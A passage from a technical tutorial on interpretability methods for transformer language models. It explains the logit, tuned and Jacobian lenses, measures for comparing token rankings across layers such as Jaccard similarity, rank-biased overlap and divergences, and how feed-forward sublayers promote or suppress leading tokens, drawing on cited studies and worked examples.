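The third coordinate has no direct effect on the logits, but the next layer may still use it. Suppose the next layer adds (0, −3, 0) whenever the third coordinate is above 5. The state becomes (10, −2, 20) and B becomes the top-ranked token. The logit lens would attribute the whole switch to the second layer, although it would not have happened without the first.

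In real models, the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the state has coordinates, so few directions have no effect on the logits. But later layers can turn a weak effect on the logits into a strong one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives examples using function vectors. Nadaf made each one by averaging the model's state over prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and subtracting the average over prompts without them. Adding this vector to the state at the last token often makes the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

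Nadaf found that some vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time but gave an incoherent list of tokens when projected onto the vocabulary. They worked best when added in layers 2 to 8, whereas the answers became readable with the logit lens only around layers 28 to 32. These vectors would have looked like noise to a researcher who judged them by their top tokens.

Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens across 72 combinations of task and model. In 10 of them, adding the vector worked in more than 10% of cases, but the answer was not among the lens's top ten tokens that often at any layer. The reverse happened in only three. This comparison is less clear-cut, because Nadaf applied the lens to runs without the added vector. Also, in most tasks a steered answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens results covered only the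 next one.

Researchers usually keep only the top of a token ranking, which discards information even when the unembedding can decode it. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could recover nearly everything about the scene from the hidden states, including the colours of objects that the question did not mention. The final logits of "Yes" and "No" held mostly information that affected the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. Including more of the top logits made more of the other details recoverable. A layer that only slightly changes the top two tokens' logits may therefore still have added a good deal of information about the rest of the scene.

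### Why early states may be unreadable

Training requires only the final state to suit the unembedding. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model that rotates its states at every layer. It could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 without losing any information, yet the logit lens would produce nonsense from its intermediate states. This is less likely under ordinary training, because residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave most of the state unchanged, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, encourages many small changes instead of a few big ones. The format of the states could still change gradually across layers.

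Belrose and colleagues found several models in which the logit lens works badly:

- In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in their example.
- In the multilingual model BLOOM and in OPT-125M, the leading token was often the word the model had just read, in more than half of the layers.

The second failure is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons. If the top-ranked token changes from the input word to a plausible next word, the layer may have made a prediction, or it may only have converted an existing one into a form the unembedding can decode.

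Belrose and colleagues suggest several causes. Later updates may have an average far from zero, and the final layers may depend on that average. Setting those updates to zero then produces an input unlike any the unembedding received in training. Rogue dimensions, which can dominate a cosine, are also distributed unevenly across layers. Even without them, the covariance of the hidden states drifts gradually with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer.

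"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measures how strongly the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of context. It averages each token's probability over a large sample of text, at an intermediate layer and at the output, and computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers. Between the outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, it was only 0.0068 bits. A token can therefore rise in the logit lens simply because this bias fades with depth.

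An early fix, also by nostalgebraist, passed every state through the model's last layer before the final normalisation. This helped only partly with GPT-Neo. It complicates the comparison, because the difference between two rankings then also depends on how the last layer transforms each state.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' own solution, the tuned lens, learns a separate correction for each layer. It multiplies the state by a matrix $A_l$, adds a constant vector $b_l$, and then applies the logit lens:

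$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = U N(A_l h + b_l)$$

The pair $(A_l, b_l)$ is called a translator. The matrix $A_l$ can undo a rotation or rescale coordinates, and the constant $b_l$ can stand in for the average of the missing updates. Each translator starts as the identity and is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction, while the model stays frozen. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, roughly 66 million in all.

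The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in all the model families tested, and had much less bias towards particular tokens. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports a similar gain from a learned lens, which raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36 and showed the first signs of one computation six layers earlier. So the layer at which an answer "appears" depends heavily on the lens.

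Belrose and colleagues tested whether the translators use the same information as the model. They searched for directions in the state that strongly affect the tuned lens, then erased each direction from the model's states and measured the change in the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, though the model may process them further before they affect the output.

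The remaining weakness is that a translator may add information that the layer lacks. Belrose and colleagues train it on the model's output instead of the correct answer, which discourages it from learning facts absent from the model. But it can still learn to predict the results of later layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until the later layers, where it showed "Mars" and then "red".

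Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's advantage in roughly the first third of the model came from the constant $b_l$ alone. When they removed it, the predictions became almost identical to those of the logit lens. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about the text. It could also explain why, in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), very common tokens dominate the tuned lens's predictions in early layers, while most of the logit lens's top-ranked tokens in those layers fall outside the thousand most common.

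Separate translators can also make a layer appear to change the ranking when it adds nothing, because $(A_l, b_l)$ and $(A_{l+1}, b_{l+1})$ can turn identical states into different rankings. Using one translator for both states avoids this. Belrose and colleagues found that translators usually work on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger in Pythia 12B when they trained a translator on layers with a few unusually large coordinates and applied it to earlier layers without them. It is therefore safer to check the result with both translators where such coordinates first appear.

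### How far to trust a lens

The lens that best predicts a model's final output may not be the best at revealing its intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts that require a known intermediate concept, such as "Mars". The tuned lens matched the model's output most closely at every depth but revealed the fewest of these concepts. The logit lens revealed more, and their own Jacobian lens revealed the most.

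The Jacobian lens replaces the translator with a matrix that describes how a small change to the state affects the final state at the same position and later ones. The matrix is averaged over about a thousand prompts. Because the lens measures effects, not just correlations, it is less likely to show the answer prematurely. On multi-step prompts, removing the directions it identified changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the directions identified by the other two lenses.

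Outside tests have had mixed results. The reviewer in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B and prefers the Jacobian lens to the logit lens. A smaller test, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, found that the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token worse than the logit lens did in all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small. This is unsurprising, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens weak at predicting the next token. The lens also failed to predict later tokens in GPT-2, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose, but the test covered only two small models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well.

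The same test shows how a token can rank higher because it is common. The final normalisation in GPT-2 adds a constant that contributes the same logits to every state, and these logits were correlated with how common each token is (0.66). Removing this contribution moved the correct token's median rank under the logit lens from 43 to 910 at the first layer. The constant is the same for every state, so it cannot cause a change between two states, but it can make a token rank high before the layers have added any evidence for it.

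Lenses also produce false negatives more often than false positives, according to *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026). The study compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. The two methods agreed on about 75% of 8,864 reasoning steps. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the answer and the logit lens did not. Some of these may not be real misses, because Patchscopes runs the copied state through further layers, which may compute the answer themselves.

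Two lenses can give similar totals while disagreeing about individual prompts. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined questions that models answered wrongly although the right answer could still be read from the models' hidden states. Depending on the model, these questions made up 23 to 42% of the errors under the logit lens and 33 to 43% under a tuned lens. But of the questions identified by at least one lens, only 36 to 59% were identified by both. A finding about a particular prompt therefore needs support from more than one lens.

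The tokens can also be misleading. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) applies the logit lens to Llama-2-13B as the model rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. In the middle and upper layers, pieces of the word appear in Latin letters before the model produces the Devanagari ones. Counting only exact matches with the final output would miss that progress. The example uses this older model because Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes, so the top tokens in each layer are much harder to read.

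## Scoring the overlap between two token lists

The logit lens turns the states before and after a layer into two rankings of the whole vocabulary. The simplest way to compare the rankings is to take the $k$ highest-ranked tokens from each and count how many appear in both. Jaccard similarity converts this count into a score between 0 and 1.

### Jaccard similarity

For two top-k sets $A$ and $B$,

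$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator is the number of tokens in both sets, and the denominator is the number of distinct tokens in the two together. If the sets share $s$ tokens, each also has $k - s$ of its own, so together they contain $s + 2(k - s) = 2k - s$ distinct tokens. Therefore

$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s}$$

This is not the fraction of the list that survived, which is $s/k$. For $k = 50$:

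| Shared tokens | Fraction of each list | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A Jaccard similarity $J$ of 0.67 means that the layer replaced a fifth of the list, not a third, because the fraction of tokens shared is $s/k = 2J/(1+J)$. Geva and colleagues found a 64.5% overlap between lists of 30 tokens with and without the final normalisation. This figure is a Jaccard similarity, so it corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens.

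The conversion is exact for one pair of lists but not for an average. If a layer leaves the top 50 unchanged on one prompt and replaces all 50 tokens on another, the mean score is 0.5, which converts to 33 shared tokens. The true mean is 25.

### What overlap to expect by chance

If we draw two sets of 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token in the first has a 50 in 50,000 chance of being in the second. The expected number of shared tokens is $50 \times 50 / 50{,}000 = 0.05$, and the expected Jaccard similarity is about 0.0005. Almost any overlap looks impressive compared with this chance level. For example, three shared tokens give a similarity of 0.03, which is about 60 times as high.

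Real token lists overlap more than random draws would, because some tokens rank high whatever the prompt. Under the tuned lens, very common tokens rank high in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after the first layer more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Belrose and colleagues showed that different tokens rank high under the logit lens. If 20 tokens appear in every top 50 at some layer, the lists for two unrelated prompts have a Jaccard similarity of at least 20/80 = 0.25, or 500 times the chance level.

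A more informative baseline compares the list before the layer on one prompt with the list after it on a different prompt. If the overlap is 0.60 when both lists come from the same prompt and 0.25 when they come from different prompts, the difference is due to something specific to the prompt.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses both the measure and a shuffled baseline, but to compare a model's weights. Each component vector in a feed-forward sublayer is paired with a key, a vector in the sublayer's first matrix that determines how much weight the component vector gets on a given input. Dar and colleagues projected the keys and component vectors of GPT-2 medium onto the vocabulary and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair's top 100 tokens. True pairs overlapped more than pairs shuffled within the same layer.

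This experiment used no prompts, and a high score meant that two vectors were related. In a before-and-after comparison, a high score means that the layer changed the token list little. Dar and colleagues also write that about 5% of the pairs have "at least 15%" overlap. That means at least 15 shared tokens if the percentage is a fraction of the list, but at least 27 if it is Jaccard similarity, so it helps to state which measure a percentage uses.

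The baseline used for cosines also helps test whether a layer's update was special: the update is replaced with one from another prompt, rescaled to the same length. If the overlap is just as low with the borrowed update, the change in the list is little evidence that the real one was special. Shuffling prompts doesn't test this, because even an irrelevant update may leave most of the list in place.

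### Order, probability and the choice of k

Geva and colleagues illustrate a feed-forward update with two short lists of animals. Before the update, the ranking is cow, cat, dog, goat, horse, bear. Afterwards, it is dog, cat, goat, horse, cow, bear. The Jaccard similarity depends on where we cut the lists:

| $k$ | Shared tokens | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | cat | 0.33 |
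| 3 | cat, dog | 0.50 |
| 4 | cat, dog, goat | 0.60 |
| 5 | all except bear | 1 |
| 6 | all | 1 |

Depending on $k$, the same update can look like a complete change or no change. At $k = 6$ the score is 1 even though the leading token has changed from "cow" to "dog", because the score compares the two lists as sets and ignores order.

Jaccard similarity also ignores probability. Here are two invented cases with $k = 50$:

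- **Swapped leaders:** "dog" has a probability of 98% and "cow" 2%, and the layer swaps them. The other 48 tokens have negligible probabilities and stay in the list. The Jaccard similarity is 1, although the prediction has reversed.
- **Replaced tail:** "dog" has a probability of 98% before and after the layer. The layer replaces the other 49 tokens, which account for the remaining 2%. The Jaccard similarity is 1/99, or about 0.01, although the prediction has hardly changed.

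Something like the second case can easily happen when $k$ is large, because many tokens far down the ranking have almost the same logit and a small update can push them across the cutoff. A small $k$ makes the score coarse. At $k = 3$, for instance, the only possible values are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.

Published values of $k$ range from 5, in work on Llama models, to 100, in Dar and colleagues' experiment, with 50 used in a study of factual recall in GPT-J, so their scores are not directly comparable. Reporting the overlap at several values of $k$, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50, shows whether a layer changed the top of the list or only the lower part.

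### Scores that depend on order

*How Many Topics?* (2014), a paper on topic models, describes average overlap, which is the mean fraction of shared tokens at every depth from 1 to some maximum. For the animals, the fractions are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.65. The top of the list counts more because the first token is included at all six depths and the sixth at only one.

Rank-biased overlap gives explicit control over this weighting. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, developed it for lists such as search results, which are often incomplete and have only some items in common. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give a formula equivalent to

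$$\text{RBO} = (1 - p) \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

where $A_d$ is the fraction of tokens that the two lists share at depth $d$. The persistence $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights decline. With $p = 0.5$, depth 1 has half of the total weight. With $p = 0.9$ it has a tenth, and the average depth, by weight, is 10.

A truncated list gives only upper and lower bounds on the score. For the six animals, rank-biased overlap is between 0.31 and 0.32 with $p = 0.5$, which is low because the leading token changed. With $p = 0.9$, it could be from 0.53 to 0.81, because about half of the weight lies below sixth place. This uncertainty is rarely a problem with the logit lens, which ranks the whole vocabulary. At $p = 0.9$, depths beyond 50 have only 0.5% of the weight.

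Ties can be a problem, though. Many models compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so different tokens often receive the same logit. If the software sorts tied tokens by token ID, they appear in the same order in both lists. Corsi and Urbano found that breaking ties this way inflates the measured similarity between lists of search results. They derive a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over all ways of breaking the ties. Computing the logits in 32-bit precision avoids most ties.

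Rank-biased overlap is a good choice when you care about the order near the top of the lists but not about any particular token. For a fixed set of candidates, such as the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question, a standard rank correlation is easier to interpret. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 15 pairs of animals, 10 are in the same order and 5 are in opposite order, so the correlation is (10 − 5)/15, or about 0.33.

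Kendall's and Spearman's correlations require the two lists to contain the same items, which two top-k lists rarely do. If we computed the correlations over the whole vocabulary, nearly every pair would consist of tokens with no realistic chance of coming next. Using only tokens that appear in at least one top-k list pushes the correlation down, because a token that appears in only one list necessarily ranks high there and lower in the other.

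### Following one token

If the question is whether a layer helped the model reach "Paris", the most direct measure is the change in that token's log-probability or rank. Let $z_w$ be the logit of token $w$ before the layer and $z'_w$ its logit afterwards. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ be the sums of $e^{\text{logit}}$ over the whole vocabulary. Then

$$\log p'(w) - \log p(w) = (z'_w - z_w) - (\log Z' - \log Z)$$

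The second bracket is the same for every token. The probability of "Paris" can fall even though its logit rises, if the layer raises the logits of other tokens more. The bracket cancels out when we compare two tokens, so the change in the logit of "Paris" minus the change in the logit of "Lyon" shows which of the two the layer favoured.

Log-probability measures proportional change, so a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. Rank depends on how the probabilities of other tokens change. If "cow" falls from 50% to 20% and "dog" falls from 40% to 30%, "dog" moves into first place even though it has become less likely. Rank is also useful deep in the list, where a token can climb thousands of places while its probability stays negligible.

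The researcher has to choose which token to follow, and when the model is wrong, the correct token differs from the one the model outputs. Following one token also misses equivalent answers that start with a different token, and doesn't measure what else the layer changed.

### Comparing whole distributions

Divergences use all the probabilities and need no cutoff. For two distributions $p$ and $q$, the KL divergence is

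$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is not symmetric, and it becomes very large if $q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $p$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

With natural logarithms, Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. It ranks the two invented changes by size in the opposite order from Jaccard similarity. Swapping the top tokens gives 0.60, close to the maximum, while replacing the tail gives only 0.014.

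Jensen–Shannon divergence is a good measure of how much a layer changed the prediction as a whole, but it is poor at detecting early progress towards an answer, because a token that moves from 4,000th to 400th place may have a negligible probability both before and after the layer. It can also be positive when no token changes rank, for instance if a layer flattens the distribution by halving all the logits.

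Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Microscope* how much the choice of score can matter. They trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal scores whether its answer was correct. One classifier used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions before and after each feed-forward sublayer. Another used several features of the logit-lens distribution at each layer, including the rank and log-probability of the token the model went on to output.

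Each classifier's score is the chance that it rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the classifier using the divergence scored 0.72 to 0.77, depending on the model, and the one using the other features scored 0.75 to 0.85. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the scores were 0.54 to 0.56 with the divergence and 0.71 to 0.94 with the other features. The second classifier had more information, including features of the final output, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the divergence scores show that the size of a change in the distribution can be informative on one task and nearly useless on another. The divergence is called the "parametric knowledge score", although it measures any change in the distribution, whether or not stored knowledge caused it.

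Computing KL divergence from truncated lists takes more care than computing Jaccard similarity. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) saved only the top 256 tokens at each layer of six open models. To compare a layer with the final output, Hu combined the two lists, gave each token missing from one list a probability of $10^{-9}$ there, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

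The result depends on that small number. If we ignore the rescaling, a token with a probability of 1% at the layer and none in the final list adds 0.16 to the divergence. If the small number were $10^{-6}$, the token would add only 0.09. Rescaling can also hide how spread out an early distribution is, because much of its probability may lie outside the top 256.

It is safer to calculate the divergence over the full vocabulary while the model runs and save only the result. If storage allows a few hundred probabilities, another option is to save the probabilities of the same tokens from both distributions and group the rest into one category. Grouping tokens cannot increase the divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the full divergence.

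### Comparing with the previous state or the final output

Comparing the token lists from before and after a layer measures how much that layer changed the list. A researcher can also compare the list after the layer with the final output's list to measure how close it is to the model's answer. The two comparisons can give quite different results for the same model.

*Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared adjacent layers of LLaVA-1.5, a 32-layer model that describes images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between adjacent layers was high early on and close to zero after about layer 18, apart from late jumps for some words, such as "boy" and "standing". Yet when the researchers skipped from around that point to the last five layers, the descriptions had little in common with the originals. They show only a few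 examples, but the result makes sense because small changes add up. If each layer replaces 5 of the top 50 tokens, every adjacent pair has a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, but after ten layers none of the original tokens may remain.

Comparing adjacent layers also doesn't show whether a change lasts. Lincroft and colleagues point out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. Comparing each layer with the final output shows this. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* defines the "decision flip rate" as how often a layer's top-ranked token differs from the final one. In Pythia 6.9B, when one of the ten most common tokens ranked first after the first layer, a different token ranked first at the end almost 80% of the time. Hu's "settling layer" is the first layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same through to the final output. In gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI,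 the median settling layer was 87% of the way through the network.

Being close to the final output doesn't mean that the most recent layer did the work, because the list may have been just as close before it. To measure a layer's progress, we can subtract the earlier similarity to the final output from the later one:

$$\Delta J = J(\text{after}, \text{final}) - J(\text{before}, \text{final})$$

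Suppose the list before a layer shares 20 of its 50 tokens with the final list, and the layer replaces 10 of the other 30 with tokens that are also absent from the final list. The adjacent similarity is 0.67, but $\Delta J$ is 0. If the layer had instead brought in 10 tokens from the final list, the adjacent similarity would still be 0.67, but $\Delta J$ would be 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18.

A positive $\Delta J$ can still arise because the later state is easier for the lens to decode. Comparing each state with the final lists of other prompts shows how much of the gain comes from tokens that rank high regardless of the prompt. The last layer's $\Delta J$ needs particular caution because the state after that layer produces the final output, so $J(\text{after}, \text{final})$ is always 1. Its $\Delta J$ therefore reflects whatever difference from the final list remained before that layer, even if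 most of that difference is among tokens near the cutoff that have no realistic chance of coming next.

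## Classifying how a sublayer changes the leading token

Overlap scores show how much of a token list changed, but not where a new leading token came from. It may be the token that the update ranks first, or one that was already close behind the old leader. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these possibilities by comparing three leading tokens at each feed-forward sublayer.

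### The four cases

They projected three vectors onto the vocabulary: the state just before the feed-forward sublayer (which already includes the attention update), the feed-forward update alone, and the state after the sublayer. The leading tokens then give one of four cases:

| Case | Leading token after the sublayer |
|---|---|
| Residual | Same as before, although the update ranks another token first |
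| Agreement | Same as before, and the update ranks it first too |
| Feed-forward | The update's leading token, which did not lead before |
| Composition | Neither the earlier leading token nor the update's |

A token that has the highest logit in both the earlier state and the update remains the leading token after the update, because logits add. This always holds in the model that Geva and colleagues used, which applies no normalisation after the feed-forward update. It also holds with RMSNorm, which never changes the order of a state's logits, but the constant that GPT-2's final normalisation adds can produce exceptions.

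Geva and colleagues tested a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They ran it on 4,000 random sentence beginnings from the validation set. In the vast majority of cases, the leading token stayed first, usually even though the update ranked another token first. When the leading token did change, the new one was rarely the update's top token, so most changes were composition cases. They conjectured that the feed-forward sublayer acts as a "veto" on the leading token, shifting probability to other candidates near the top.

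Much of the stability comes from the many predictions that settle early. For roughly a third of the sentence beginnings, the model's final choice already ranked first in the bottom few layers, and this share rose quickly from layer 10 onwards.

Geva and colleagues also examined 100 random composition cases from the last layer. In 66 of them, the leading token changed to a word with a distant meaning, such as from "people" to "same". In the other 34 it changed to a related word, such as from "gastric" to "stomach", though a related word can still reverse the meaning, as in the change from "later" to "earlier". Even the last feed-forward sublayer can therefore change a prediction substantially. The counts don't measure how often the new word was a better prediction.

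### Why the update's own leading token rarely wins

Suppose token $t$ leads before the sublayer with a logit of $z_t$, and the update adds $u_t$ to it. Another token $w$ overtakes it if

$$u_w - u_t > z_t - z_w$$

The update's own leading token has the largest $u_w$, but it may start too far behind. Here are two invented updates applied to the same state:

| | people | same | of |
|---|---|---|---|
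| State before | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Update A | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| State after A | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Update B | −3.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| State after B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Update A produces a composition case, as in the earlier example with "zebra": the update's top token is "of", but "same" overtakes "people".

Whole updates are hard to interpret, and even their leading token usually results from a combination of component vectors. Geva and colleagues found that, in every layer, the update's leading token matched none of the leading tokens of the layer's 4,096 component vectors in at least about 68% of examples.

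Update B is update A with 3 subtracted from every logit. This doesn't change any probability, so the two updates have the same effect on the prediction. Yet A seems to promote "same", while B seems to veto "people". We therefore can't tell from a composition case alone whether promotion or veto happened. To distinguish them, we need a zero point, such as the average change in logit over the whole vocabulary.

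### Saturation and elimination events

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues tested the veto idea by looking at two kinds of event:

- **Saturation:** a feed-forward update moves the model's eventual output token into first place, and it stays there through all later layers.
- **Elimination:** a feed-forward update pushes the leading token out of first place. For each example, they took the update that caused the largest drop in rank.

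In the lists of animals, "cow" is eliminated, and "dog" saturates if it stays first until the end. The 2024 paper *Looking Beyond The Top-1* extends the definition of saturation to lower ranks. In an example from the paper, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second place at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third place at layer 46.

Geva and colleagues used 2,000 examples from the WikiText-103 validation set. In the 16-layer model, they analysed 1,184 saturation events before the last layer and 1,909 elimination events. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they analysed 1,579 and 1,996 such events, respectively.

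For each event, they measured how much individual component vectors added to the logit of the token that rose or fell. They call this amount a score. They computed it for the 10 dominant component vectors, meaning those with the greatest length after weighting, and for 10 random ones from the same layer. The table gives the scores from the dominant vectors, averaged over events:

| Model and event | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
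|---|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model, saturation | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| 16-layer model, elimination | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, saturation | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, elimination | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

The random vectors' scores stayed within 0.02 of zero in the 16-layer model and within 0.2 in GPT-2.

Tokens that rose to first place had higher maximum scores than tokens that lost it. For eliminated tokens, the positive and negative scores were about equally large and the mean was close to zero. Geva and colleagues concluded that feed-forward sublayers work mainly by promotion, meaning that a token loses first place because the update raises other tokens above it rather than pushing it down.

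The evidence is much stronger for GPT-2 than for the 16-layer model. In GPT-2, the ten dominant vectors together added about 13 to the logit of a promoted token and about 1 to that of an eliminated one. In the 16-layer model, they added less than 0.1 even to the logits of promoted tokens, so the argument for that model depends on the highest scores alone.

The ten vectors are also only 0.24% of those in a layer and typically account for about 5% of the total weighted length. Thousands of small negative scores from the rest could push a token down unnoticed. Using zero as the reference point also matters, because a token with a score of 0 still falls relative to tokens that gain. A more direct test would compare the eliminated token's scores with those of the token that overtook it.

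### Promotion and veto at different depths

Geva and colleagues' results suggest that promotion is not the only mechanism in the last layers. In layers 23 and 24 of GPT-2 and layers 14 to 16 of the other model, some dominant component vectors gave the leading token strongly negative scores. The extreme scores came from under 2% of the component vectors, which promote either rare tokens or very common ones. These vectors were mostly active on very short inputs or easy predictions, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting rare tokens may leave the top of the ranking unchanged.

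McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found clearer signs of suppression in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each logit relative to the vocabulary average to fix the zero point. Late feed-forward sublayers often lowered the logit of the token the model eventually output. When the researchers replaced the output of an attention sublayer that promoted this token, the later feed-forward sublayers lowered its logit less, so the suppression depends partly on the earlier promotion. The suppression is weaker than a veto because the token still ranked first.

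*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) also found a change with depth in the feed-forward weights of 12 newer models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Each feed-forward neuron detects certain directions in the state and adds a multiple of its own component vector. Neurons in early-middle layers tended to strengthen a direction they detected, while those in later layers tended more to weaken it. This would fit promotion followed by suppression, but the directions need not correspond to leading tokens.

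*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a kind of suppression much earlier in the network. In five of seven model families, each layer's update pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and came mainly from feed-forward sublayers. Doubling one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that update.

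The next layer was also selective, almost completely reversing some directions and reinforcing others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, promotion and veto are two steps of one process. However, they compared updates as vectors, so their results don't show how often the leading token changed.

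Knowing how often a sublayer changes the leading token may not be enough to tell whether it helped. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) examined the last feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 Small on 77,950 tokens where the prediction already seemed settled. The sublayer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. But the correct token's average probability fell by two percentage points.

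### Where character counts get lost

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to find which sublayers turn a model away from a correct answer. The models had to count letters by completing prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The paper tested Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion, each in base and instruction-tuned versions.

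The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Yet linear classifiers could predict the correct count from the state at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so some of the information may have been lost between the two positions.

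Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens before each attention sublayer, before each feed-forward sublayer and to the final state. Any two neighbouring readings have just one sublayer between them. At each point, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the count the model went on to give. If this gap widened across a sublayer, they counted the increase as suppression by that sublayer. These are the averages over about 100 wrong answers, in percentage points:

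| Sublayer | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward | 4 | negligible |
| Last attention | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last feed-forward | 8 | 7.5 |

The larger and instruction-tuned models had similar patterns.

The results are good evidence that later layers shift towards the wrong answer, but weaker evidence that they suppress the correct one. The gap between the two counts' probabilities widens by 10 points whether the correct count falls from 30% to 20% or the wrong count rises from 40% to 50%, if the other stays the same. The gap is always positive at the end because only wrong answers were selected. A small gap in earlier layers doesn't mean that the correct count was ahead, because both counts may have had almost no probability there.

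As a causal check, Datta and colleagues copied activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with a different word or letter. In Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one attention head, which they place in the last layer, moved the model away from the first prompt's correct answer by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. This only partly supports the finding about late attention, because they chose pairs in which the model favoured the correct answer on the first prompt, whereas the logit-lens results came from wrong answers. They also consider this method less precise than the logit lens for isolating suppression.

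### Other late changes

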